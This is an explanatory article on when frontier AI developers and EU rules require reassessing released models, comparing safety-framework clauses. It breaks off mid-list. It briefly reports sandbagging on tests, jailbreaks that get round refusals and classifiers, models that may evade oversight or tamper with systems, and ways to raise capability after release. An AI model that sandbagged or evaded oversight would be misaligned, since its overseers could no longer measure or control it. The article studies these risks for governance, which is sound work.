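# Misuse reports, incidents and outside findings as triggers for reassessing released AI models

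## Why would a released model need to be assessed again?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of current ability. People can misuse some of these abilities to cause harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software so that developers can repair them can also help attackers break in. Each of these companies therefore publishes a safety framework, a policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and how it responds to the results.

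The main tests come before release, but people keep using the model for months or years afterwards. During that time, new evidence about it emerges as investigators catch criminals using it, researchers publish new results, and accidents happen. A reassessment is any formal reopening of a judgement that the developer made about the model. The developer may repeat the tests for dangerous abilities or examine only the protections around the model. A trigger is an event or finding that must or may start a reassessment under a framework or law.

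### How a developer decides to release a model

Assessment starts with a threat model, an account of who might use AI to cause severe harm and by what steps. The developer uses it to set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High biological threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

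Testers next run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do in a dangerous domain. A refusal reveals little about what the model knows, so testers usually work with a version whose refusals the developer has reduced or removed. They also give it tools, carefully written prompts and sometimes extra training. These ways of drawing out a model's full ability are called elicitation.

The tests differ greatly in cost and in what they can establish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's survey of practice, describes a cheap approach that takes days, in which developers compare a new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe. Testers may also look for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, which can take up to a couple of weeks. In the most realistic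 trials, novices attempt a large part of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without it. These trials measure counterfactual uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. They cost so much that the Forum doubts developers can run one for every model.

The developer then makes a capability determination, its formal decision on whether the model has reached a threshold. Scores alone don't settle the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs them with other evidence, including how sound the tests were. The developer may remain uncertain. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Some weeks later, company officials told reporters that Astra needed additional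 safety measures before launch, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026).

Those measures, called safeguards, keep a capability from being misused. They include training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. The developer tests how well they work and estimates the remaining risk. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also requires a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Finally, someone with authority decides whether to accept the risk. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person the chief executive names makes that decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling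 Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate.

A high rating does not by itself prevent release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with ratings of Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. The rating determines how strong the safeguards must be, so if it is too low, the developer may have built too little protection.

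Outside testers have little time to catch such an error. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, says in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it received access on 26 October and delivered its final report eighteen days later, on 13 November. The model launched four days after that.

### How the judgement can fail while the model stays the same

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same after release unless the developer updates them. The abilities it shows can still change, because they also depend on its prompts, tools and working conditions, and a test covers only a particular set of these. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on those that may emerge in real use and misuse. It repeated this principle in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it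 wrote to meet new legal requirements.

A hypothetical developer gives its model 100 tasks in breaking into computer systems, and the model solves 20. The developer had decided beforehand that a score of 40 would call for a closer look, so it records the model as below the threshold. A few months later, somebody writes better software around the model that lets it keep notes, run its own code and start again after a mistake. The model now solves 45 tasks, although its weights have not changed. The release test had shown that the model could solve at least 20 tasks, but the developer had only assumed that other people's methods would not improve enough to bring it to 40.

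Developers know this and leave a safety margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time. In the example, an alert threshold of 30 would still have missed the problem. Nobody can reliably calculate how large the margin should be, because it depends on techniques that do not yet exist. Google also concedes that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a capability than the company put into testing for it. It makes an exception for AI research, where it expects no other group to try harder than its own staff.

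A reassessment can lower a rating as well as raise it, because the principle concerns only elicitation and a score can be too high for other reasons. If the test questions leaked into the training data, the model may be repeating answers it has seen. A laboratory trial may give participants equipment and a clear goal that a real attacker would have to find alone.

The release result can become outdated simply because users find better ways to prompt the model. They share what works, and the Forum observes that techniques often improve rapidly just after a launch. Testers may also discover that a model had deliberately underperformed on the test, which is known as sandbagging.

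New tools and agent software, which lets a model carry out a long series of steps on its own, can supply what a model lacked, such as memory, web access or a way to check its work. Another model can also serve as a tool. A model that has good ideas but cannot execute them may pass a safety test, and so may a model that executes well but lacks good ideas. An attacker who combines the two can get past the obstacles that stopped each alone.

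Computing power matters because a user can pay for more attempts, or for longer reasoning on each. If a model succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% for one attempt, 64% for twenty and 92% for fifty, so a test that allowed only one attempt would make the model look weak. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a model fails at some tasks every time. Still, the calculation is a fair guide when the attacker can tell a success from a failure, for example by checking whether a program gains access to a system.

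Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, is a partial exception to the rule that a released model's weights stay the same. It leaves the original unchanged but gives the user an altered copy, which may be stronger in one field or no longer refuse requests that the original would. OpenAI tailors its tests to the access it expects people to have. If it tests a model without fine-tuning and later lets users fine-tune it, the earlier results don't cover the altered copies.

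A change in who uses the model can invalidate the original assessment even if nothing technical changes. A developer might first offer a model to a few security firms it has vetted, and rely on their good faith as one of its safeguards. Once anyone can open an account, the developer loses that safeguard, and refusals and monitoring have to make up for the loss.

Safeguards also become less effective as attackers find ways around them. A jailbreak is a prompt or method that gets around a model's refusals or the classifiers that guard it, and people keep looking for new ones as long as the model is available. Anthropic expects its protections against chemical and biological misuse to stay adequate, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

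Finally, conditions outside the model can change. Defenders may repair the flaws it was good at finding, or criminals may build the networks they need to exploit its help at scale. A rival may release an equally capable model with weaker protections, so blocking a request on one service achieves less. Such a release affects the risk but not necessarily the model's rating. OpenAI's High biological threshold compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google's misuse thresholds use a world without generative AI as their baseline. A rival's release changes neither comparison, although Google does consider what other public models offer when it estimates the remaining risk.

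### Where later evidence comes from

Post-market monitoring is the collection of evidence about a model's use and effects after release. Developers collect some of this evidence by monitoring their users' accounts. OpenAI says it may also learn of incidents from users, regulators and the press, among other channels. Government testers contribute too, as with the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document issued with that model. These sources differ in what they see.

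| Signal | Who produces it | What it directly observes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence report | Usually a developer or a security firm | How identified attackers used AI models, among those investigators caught |
| User report | Customers and members of the public | A particular answer or action in ordinary use |
| Bug bounty submission | Outside researchers seeking a reward for finding flaws | A way round a safeguard, often with steps to repeat it |
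| Published study | Academic, commercial and independent researchers | Performance with the study's own prompts, tools and budget |
| Government test | State institutes | Capability, behaviour or safeguard strength under the access they have |
| Incident report | Developers, victims, regulators or journalists | A harm or near miss and some of the events behind it |

Misuse reports, incidents and outside findings do not in themselves determine what a model can do. A threat-intelligence report may show that a gang used a model to write malicious code, but not whether the gang could have managed without it. A developer that is unsure what a signal means can run a light-touch evaluation, which is a short, cheap test of whether a full assessment is needed.

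### Four judgements that new evidence can reopen

The release process produces a capability determination, a judgement that the safeguards suffice, and an assessment of the overall risk. All three depend on the framework, which can also be wrong. New evidence may undermine one of them without affecting the others. When OpenAI explained its plans for stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, it cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and separately listed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical cyber threshold.

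The score of 45 in the invented example bears on the capability determination. If the researchers obtained it on a version without refusals or classifiers, they learned nothing about whether those protections work. The overall risk may not change either, because a developer that could not rule out the higher capability at release may already have built safeguards for it. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

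When a user tricks a released model into explaining a dangerous procedure, the developer learns that a safeguard failed. If its testers had already removed the model's refusals and seen it give the same explanation, the developer learns nothing new about what the model can do. But if the user got a better answer than the testers ever did, their tests also failed to draw out the model's full capabilities.

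SecureBio saw the same separation between capability and safeguards when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. It found no distinct step change in biological capability. But with the surrounding classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in one layer of protection and the other layers covered it.

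The overall risk assessment includes things that no threshold measures, such as how a model tends to behave when it has the opportunity to do damage. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a class of harms short of catastrophe, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Such incidents can raise a developer's estimate of the likelihood of harm even if testers hadn't missed any of the model's abilities. However, Anthropic disclosed two more capable internal models in the same report, so the incidents may not fully explain the change.

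Evidence can also show that a framework is missing a category of risk, even if every existing rating is correct. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, saying the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. If investigators later found a political influence campaign that caused harm that severe, the framework would have no persuasion threshold to assess the model against. Frameworks also change for reasons unrelated to any one model's scores. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company then separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

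## What do developers' safety frameworks say must follow from outside evidence?

New evidence can undermine one of these judgements without obliging the developer to reopen it. The obligation depends on what the developer has promised and on the laws behind some of those promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers reword their frameworks, ranked the verbs they use by strength. "Must" and "will" rank highest, along with plain statements of practice such as "we test", followed by "aim to" and "expect to", then "may" and "could".

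The difference between "may" and "will" matters less if the developer also decides whether the condition for retesting has been met. A company that "may" retest a model after an incident can decline to. If it "will" retest once it determines that the risk has changed, it must do so after making that determination, but nobody can force it to make one. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a somewhat stricter condition, because a regulator could later argue that the grounds existed whatever the company believed.

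When Zhu published the study in September 2026, the current frameworks were version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second document for legal compliance.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google deals with evidence after release most directly in a short clause on "post-deployment processes". Under this clause, its safeguards, safety cases and assessments of residual risk (the risk left once safeguards are in place) "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", including information about incidents. If staff make a material change to a safety case, they will submit it to "the appropriate governance function" for review. The clause therefore requires a review only if Google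 chooses to make such a change. Google sets no deadline and does not promise to publish the outcome.

In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google wrote that a safety case "will be updated". Zhu found that version 3.0 weakened this seven months later to "may be updated if deemed necessary". The same revision replaced three named councils with an unnamed governance function, so outsiders can no longer tell who would review the evidence. Version 3.1 kept the word "may", although it strengthened ten of the 16 existing commitments that Zhu judged to have changed materially.

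The clause also applies only to models that have reached one of Google's Critical Capability Levels or lower Tracked Capability Levels. Google added the lower levels in 2026 for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model is below all of these levels, Google deems its risk acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed to cause such harm. Such a model has no residual risk assessment or safety case to update. An outside finding about it could still matter a great deal, because if Google has rated the model too low, people may be using it without the safeguards its abilities call for.

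To correct the rating, Google would have to reopen the capability determination. It makes that determination through a "critical capability assessment", which it runs before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff look for such gains with a less intensive comparison, typically after a round of further training. They consider the version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may add lightweight versions of the dangerous-capability tests. This process starts only when there is a new version, so it is not triggered when someone discovers a better way to use the old one.

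Other passages come closer to covering an unchanged model. Google conducts its risk management process "both before and after deployment", but only "as appropriate". It also conducts "further analysis", which includes reviewing external evaluations and the results of post-market monitoring. The present tense makes this a firm commitment on Zhu's scale, but Google again adds "as appropriate". It mentions better tools, training, processes, policies and response efforts as outcomes, but not a new rating. Google also "may" run its tests more often if the pace of AI progress suggests that its safety margin has become too small.

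The best argument for a duty to respond to outside evidence rests on Google's alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, Google "will assess the proximity of the model" to the Critical Capability Level above it. The thresholds can draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. The hypothetical hacking model from earlier solved 20 tasks at release and 45 after outsiders wrote better software for it. With an alert threshold of 30, Google would have to assess how close the model was to the Critical Capability Level if it accepted the outsiders' score, but no clause obliges it to accept outside scores.

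In one case, Google does commit to reassessing models that have not changed. It tracks a level of stealth and situational awareness at which a model may understand its circumstances well enough to get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches that level, Google "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of the danger that the model acts against human control, but the company does not specify how often. These assessments reconsider overall risk but not the model's rating.

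Google makes firmer commitments about reviewing its framework than about reassessing any single model. It will review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Relevant outside research counts as evidence in that review. Afterwards, Google "may" update its risk areas, thresholds, tests and safeguards.

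### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a firmer clause on safeguards. If the company finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. A bug bounty submission that OpenAI's staff can reproduce would clearly qualify. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides. The clause does not cover evidence that OpenAI rated a model's capabilities too low.

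A separate rule can reopen the capability determination. The Preparedness Framework applies again to an existing model if OpenAI changes the deployment conditions so much that its earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply, for example by letting users fine-tune the model or by releasing the weights. Outsiders who write better software for a model don't change how OpenAI deploys it, so the jump from 20 tasks to 45 would fall outside the rule.

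Zhu points out two other passages in the Preparedness Framework that are relevant to later evidence. According to a footnote, a model derived from one rated below High, for instance by fine-tuning, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI had promised in an earlier version to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the new version keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. OpenAI included neither of these in the list of twelve changes it published with the new version.

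OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, comes closer to covering outside evidence about an unchanged model. OpenAI can run a light-touch evaluation when it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have changed materially. That is a low bar, but the framework says only that OpenAI "may" run these tests "from time to time". OpenAI would use the results to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or whether to update its Model Report, which records the company's assessment of the model's risks and safeguards.

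OpenAI's wording is firmer for models subject to the EU's AI Act. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting a model's risks, it "will" complete a systemic risk assessment and then update the Model Report "as appropriate". It uses "systemic risks" to mean risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its examples of possible grounds are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

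Of all the clauses in Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's texts, this one provides the strongest basis for reassessing an unchanged model after an outside event, because a serious incident can happen without a new version. OpenAI also includes capability evaluations in its systemic risk assessments, so an incident could lead to new tests of what the model can do. But a serious incident is only an example of what could trigger the duty, and OpenAI judges whether a particular one does. The clause sets no deadline. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments when a model launches, but makes no such promise about later updates.

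OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice. The exemption for an upcoming release saves duplicate work, but it does not require OpenAI to withdraw the older model.

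The exemption for unchanged capabilities is hard to apply to outside evidence, because OpenAI treats its own test results as a lower bound. The company does not specify whether "capabilities" means everything the weights could do with the best possible methods or only what people have so far managed to get out of the model. Under the first meaning, capabilities stay the same when researchers find a better method, so almost every unmodified model is exempt. Under the second, OpenAI has to look at outside results before it can claim the exemption.

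OpenAI handles incidents under a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan and has published an outline of its steps. Staff first decide whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams investigate the root cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if necessary. OpenAI then takes longer-term measures to address the root cause and holds a retrospective "if needed". It also determines whether it must report the incident to the authorities.

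None of these published steps is a new capability test. Investigators may well find that a model did something its evaluators had thought it couldn't do, and OpenAI lists incident investigations among the sources for its risk assessments. But the outline has no step where the response team passes such a finding to the people who rate models. The duty to reassess, which covers only models under the EU Act, appears in a different part of the document, so readers have to connect it to the incident plan themselves.

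When OpenAI approves a model, it also documents why it considers the risks acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". It promises only to document these conditions. If it published them, outsiders could check whether any had occurred and treat them as triggers for reassessment.

OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may address harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, better than tests before launch. It still calls its approach to these risks exploratory and has set no capability tiers for them, so, as under the Preparedness Framework, there is no rating to reassess.

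OpenAI will assess its Frontier Governance Framework at least every twelve months. The company's lawyers also consider other reasons for an assessment, including incidents elsewhere in the industry. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI will publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

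Anthropic mostly reassesses its models on a schedule. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model Anthropic has publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic therefore reviews even unchanged models at least twice a year, without any trigger. Each report must set out the evidence about the models' capabilities, how well the safeguards work, and the remaining risk from each threat. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

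Once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also publishes a version in which it discloses each redaction and tries to give a brief reason for it. This is the clearest promise to publish a reassessment in any of these texts, but it does not guarantee new tests. Anthropic must report its evaluations and, "as appropriate", other evidence it considered, and for an older model it could rely on results from the original release.

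Between reports, Anthropic will publish an analysis of a single model in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research, in which case it must publish within 30 days. Incidents, misuse reports and outside studies do not by themselves require an analysis. Evidence that arrives just after the cut-off date for one report could therefore wait about seven months for a public analysis, if Anthropic publishes the next report six months after that one and adds nothing in between.

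Anthropic can act sooner without publishing anything. Its protections against chemical and biological misuse include bug bounties and threat intelligence, which it uses for "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". It also promises to keep measures at least as robust as the present ones. Outside evidence therefore continually informs its judgement about safeguards, but Anthropic does not say at what point a finding must lead to a decision.

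If an employee reports that Anthropic may have broken its own policy, the company will promptly investigate, correct the problem if the report proves true, and update the board every quarter. For outsiders, Anthropic (2026) lists a form for security flaws, bug bounty programmes and an email address for jailbreaks and other safety problems, but the policy contains no similar duty to investigate what they report.

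In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and described it as covering cyber offence and how the company responds to safety incidents. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyber offence, so an investigators' report of criminals using Claude, Anthropic's model, to break into networks bears mainly on the compliance framework. Zhu found that Anthropic had issued four versions of that framework by July 2026 and withdrawn the first three. Anthropic's list of changes is still available, but outsiders cannot check it against the earlier texts.

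### Firmer and looser texts elsewhere

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is mainly meant to show how a developer might follow the EU's Code of Practice. The imaginary developer in it will repeat its full risk assessment whenever there are material changes to a model's capabilities, its tendencies or the tools and access it has. A material change in the developer's decision to accept the risk, or in "its underlying assumptions", will also trigger a full reassessment.

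The wording on assumptions would cover the hypothetical hacking model, because its score of 45 disproved the assumption behind its release. The developer would have to reassess the model even though its weights had not changed, but would still decide what counts as material. METR does not present the draft as its recommendation, and says it does not believe the draft reduces risks to acceptable levels.

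The draft also has a check every six months with exemptions much like OpenAI's, but its test for an unchanged model is stricter. METR exempts a model only if its capabilities, tendencies, tools and access have all stayed the same, while OpenAI's exemption mentions only capabilities. A model that had begun to misbehave in long tasks without becoming more capable would lose the exemption under METR's wording but could keep it under OpenAI's. The behaviour might still give OpenAI reasonable grounds for a reassessment under its other clause.

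Some companies describe monitoring in general terms and specify little about what follows. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares developers' arrangements. Cohere, a Canadian developer, watches for unexpected patterns of use after release and has a plan to identify, track and resolve incidents, but gives no operational details. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, makes a governance board responsible for developing an incident plan for when somebody fails to comply with its framework. The paper's entry for Meta covers only risk assessments and threat modelling before release.

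Meta has since rewritten its framework. Zhu counted 57 new commitments in the 2026 version, more than in any other revision in the study. Meta also strengthened 13 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 11. These counts cover commitments of every kind, so they do not show that Meta must now respond to outside evidence in any particular way. Meta's published list of changes does not identify 34 of the 81 material changes.

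In August 2025, xAI weakened its commitment to outside testing by replacing a promise to have external teams attack its safeguards. Zhu traced four revisions of xAI's framework between February 2025 and June 2026 and found that the company had published no account of any of them. Outsiders who want to know whether xAI still commits to responding to a given kind of finding have to compare the versions line by line.

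### The dispute over discretionary wording

Critics argue that such wording makes the frameworks nearly impossible to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision. This makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word.

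The scores measure only what companies had written in their 2025 texts. A developer with vague clauses may still investigate every report thoroughly, but outsiders can't tell. Suppose a security firm reports that criminals used a model for attacks its developer had thought it incapable of, and six months later the model's rating is the same. If the framework says only that the developer "may" respond, the unchanged rating could mean that experts studied the report and rejected it, or that nobody read it. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a company cannot violate a clause that only permits it to act.

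The wording has also tended to loosen over time. Zhu traced commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and found that 306 existing commitments had changed materially. Developers had weakened, removed or relocated 75% of them. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies did not identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. A language model did the first round of coding, and no second person independently checked Zhu's decisions. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it had become stronger in one respect and weaker in another, but excluding those mixed cases only lowers the 75% figure to 70%.

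In Zhu's figures, the share of weakening changes across all twelve revisions was 78% before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 72% afterwards. The law's threat of fines could still encourage weaker wording, since a company that writes "may" has less to fear from a regulator. Six revisions before that date and six after it are too few to exclude such an effect.

Developers defend discretion partly by arguing that frequent mandatory tests displace better ones. Anthropic's policy once required a comprehensive assessment every three months. In 2024 the company lengthened the interval, explaining that the old schedule had forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. This is one company's account, but it is based on experience with such a rule rather than theory.

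An event-based rule could be worse. Suppose a developer receives 300 outside signals in a year, six of which reveal a real error in a rating. If each signal required a two-week evaluation, the work would take 600 team-weeks, or about twelve teams working full time, and 98% of the evaluations would find nothing wrong. The developer could reduce the load by responding only to incidents that cause deaths or large losses, but then it would test only after the harm had occurred.

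The other defence is that any threshold set in advance will be arbitrary. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a fixed share of computing power for elicitation and a sixfold safety margin, because new research can make specific methods outdated. It also argued that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be too cautious. Google similarly warns that its assessments often involve subjective analysis because the science is still developing. Stelling and colleagues partly agree, saying that discretion may be pragmatic while so much is technically uncertain.

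Commitments to respond in a fixed way have proved harder to keep than commitments to run fixed tests. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

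These arguments are persuasive against requiring a full assessment after every signal, but they do not justify leaving every response optional. When Anthropic gave up its three-month schedule, it adopted another fixed rule, which required an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the resources and efficiency behind a model's training) or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Today it has a fixed deadline for Risk Reports, and OpenAI has a six-monthly check. Both companies evidently find some fixed triggers workable, so the disagreement is about how to respond to unexpected events.

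OpenAI does accept one duty, to validate reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing. That duty is relatively easy to fulfil, because staff can often confirm a jailbreak by repeating it. A claim that a model is more capable than its rating may take weeks to check and remain uncertain afterwards. This helps explain why developers promise less about capabilities, but they could still promise smaller steps, such as recording the claim, deciding within a set time whether to run a light-touch evaluation, and giving a reason. They would keep their discretion over testing, and outsiders could check whether they had followed those steps.

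### The clauses compared

The table covers clauses that can apply after a model's first release. "Not stated" means the developer names no decision-maker, deadline or publication for that clause.

| Text | Trigger | Wording | What it reopens | Who decides | Deadline | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 3.1 | Monitoring or incidents, for models at a capability level | May | Safeguards and overall risk | Unnamed governance function reviews material safety-case changes | Not stated | Not stated |
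| Google, 3.1 | New version with a material capability gain | Further assessment required, if Google believes the gain could undermine its case | Capability determination | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, 3.1 | Model reaches an alert threshold | Will | Capability determination | Not stated; experts advise as needed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, 3.1 | A year passes, or grounds to doubt the framework | Will review, may update | Framework | Corporate governance bodies | One year | Not stated |
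| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing | Will | Safeguards | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI significantly changes deployment conditions | Framework applies again | Capability determination and safeguards | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Not stated | For major deployments |
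| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Reason to believe the risk profile may have changed | May run a light-touch evaluation | Safeguards, or the need for a report update | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Grounds to doubt that risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident (EU models) | Will | Overall risk, which can include capabilities | Not stated; Irish board oversees | Not stated | Not stated |
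| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Six months pass | Will decide whether to update, with three exemptions | Overall risk | Not stated | Six months | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A year passes, or other factors such as industry incidents | Will | Framework | Legal function oversees updates; boards review material ones | One year | Material changes, within 30 days |
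| Anthropic, 3.4 | Three to six months pass | Will | Capabilities, safeguards and overall risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Six months | Yes, with redactions |
| Anthropic, 3.4 | More capable public model, or riskier internal one | Will | Risks of that model | Not stated | On release; 30 days for internal models | Yes |
| METR, example draft | Material change in the model, its access or the assumptions behind accepting its risk | Will | Capabilities, safeguards and overall risk | Developer to specify | Not stated | Summary of the model report |

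## What do the laws require after an incident or a new finding?

The European Union and three US states have turned some of these promises into law. After an incident, a developer may have to report it to the authorities, update a document about the model or its safety policy, or test the model again. These duties are easy to confuse, but a company can report an incident within days without testing the model, and it can revise a document using old results. Only the duty to retest produces new evidence about what the model can do, and it is the least common of the three.

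### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under Article 53, they must also keep their technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. Neither article specifies when a provider must repeat an evaluation or sets a deadline in days for reporting an incident.

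Those details are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in 2025. The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, and other developers must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Under the Code, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the type of harm. A harm counts if the model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly.

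| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts on the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response so far. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report does not have to include the root cause analysis, which covers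 the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed, so the evidence most useful for a reassessment may arrive last.

The Code's definition of "resolved" links reporting to reassessment. An incident is resolved only once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate related systemic risks. Banning the attackers' accounts would not resolve the incident if the developer had not also considered whether others could do the same thing.

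Developers must also look for evidence themselves. The Code requires "appropriate" post-market monitoring of a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects. Developers must consider suggested methods such as user feedback, bug bounties, support for academic studies, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of the model's use, but they need not adopt any particular one. For serious incidents, they must also review other sources, such as police reports, news coverage and research papers.

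Signatories of the Code run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each signatory chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its framework. The Code suggests defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the computing power available to users, or the model's tools. It does not list outside findings as trigger points, although a signatory could add them. Signatories must still take monitoring results and serious incidents into account, and must broaden the assessment or run a full one if the evidence warrants it.

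The same chapter requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It does not have to give this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

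### When a Model Report is no longer good enough

Before release, signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies accepting the model's risks. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code does not define the phrase, but it gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions under which the developer had expected its justification to fail has occurred.
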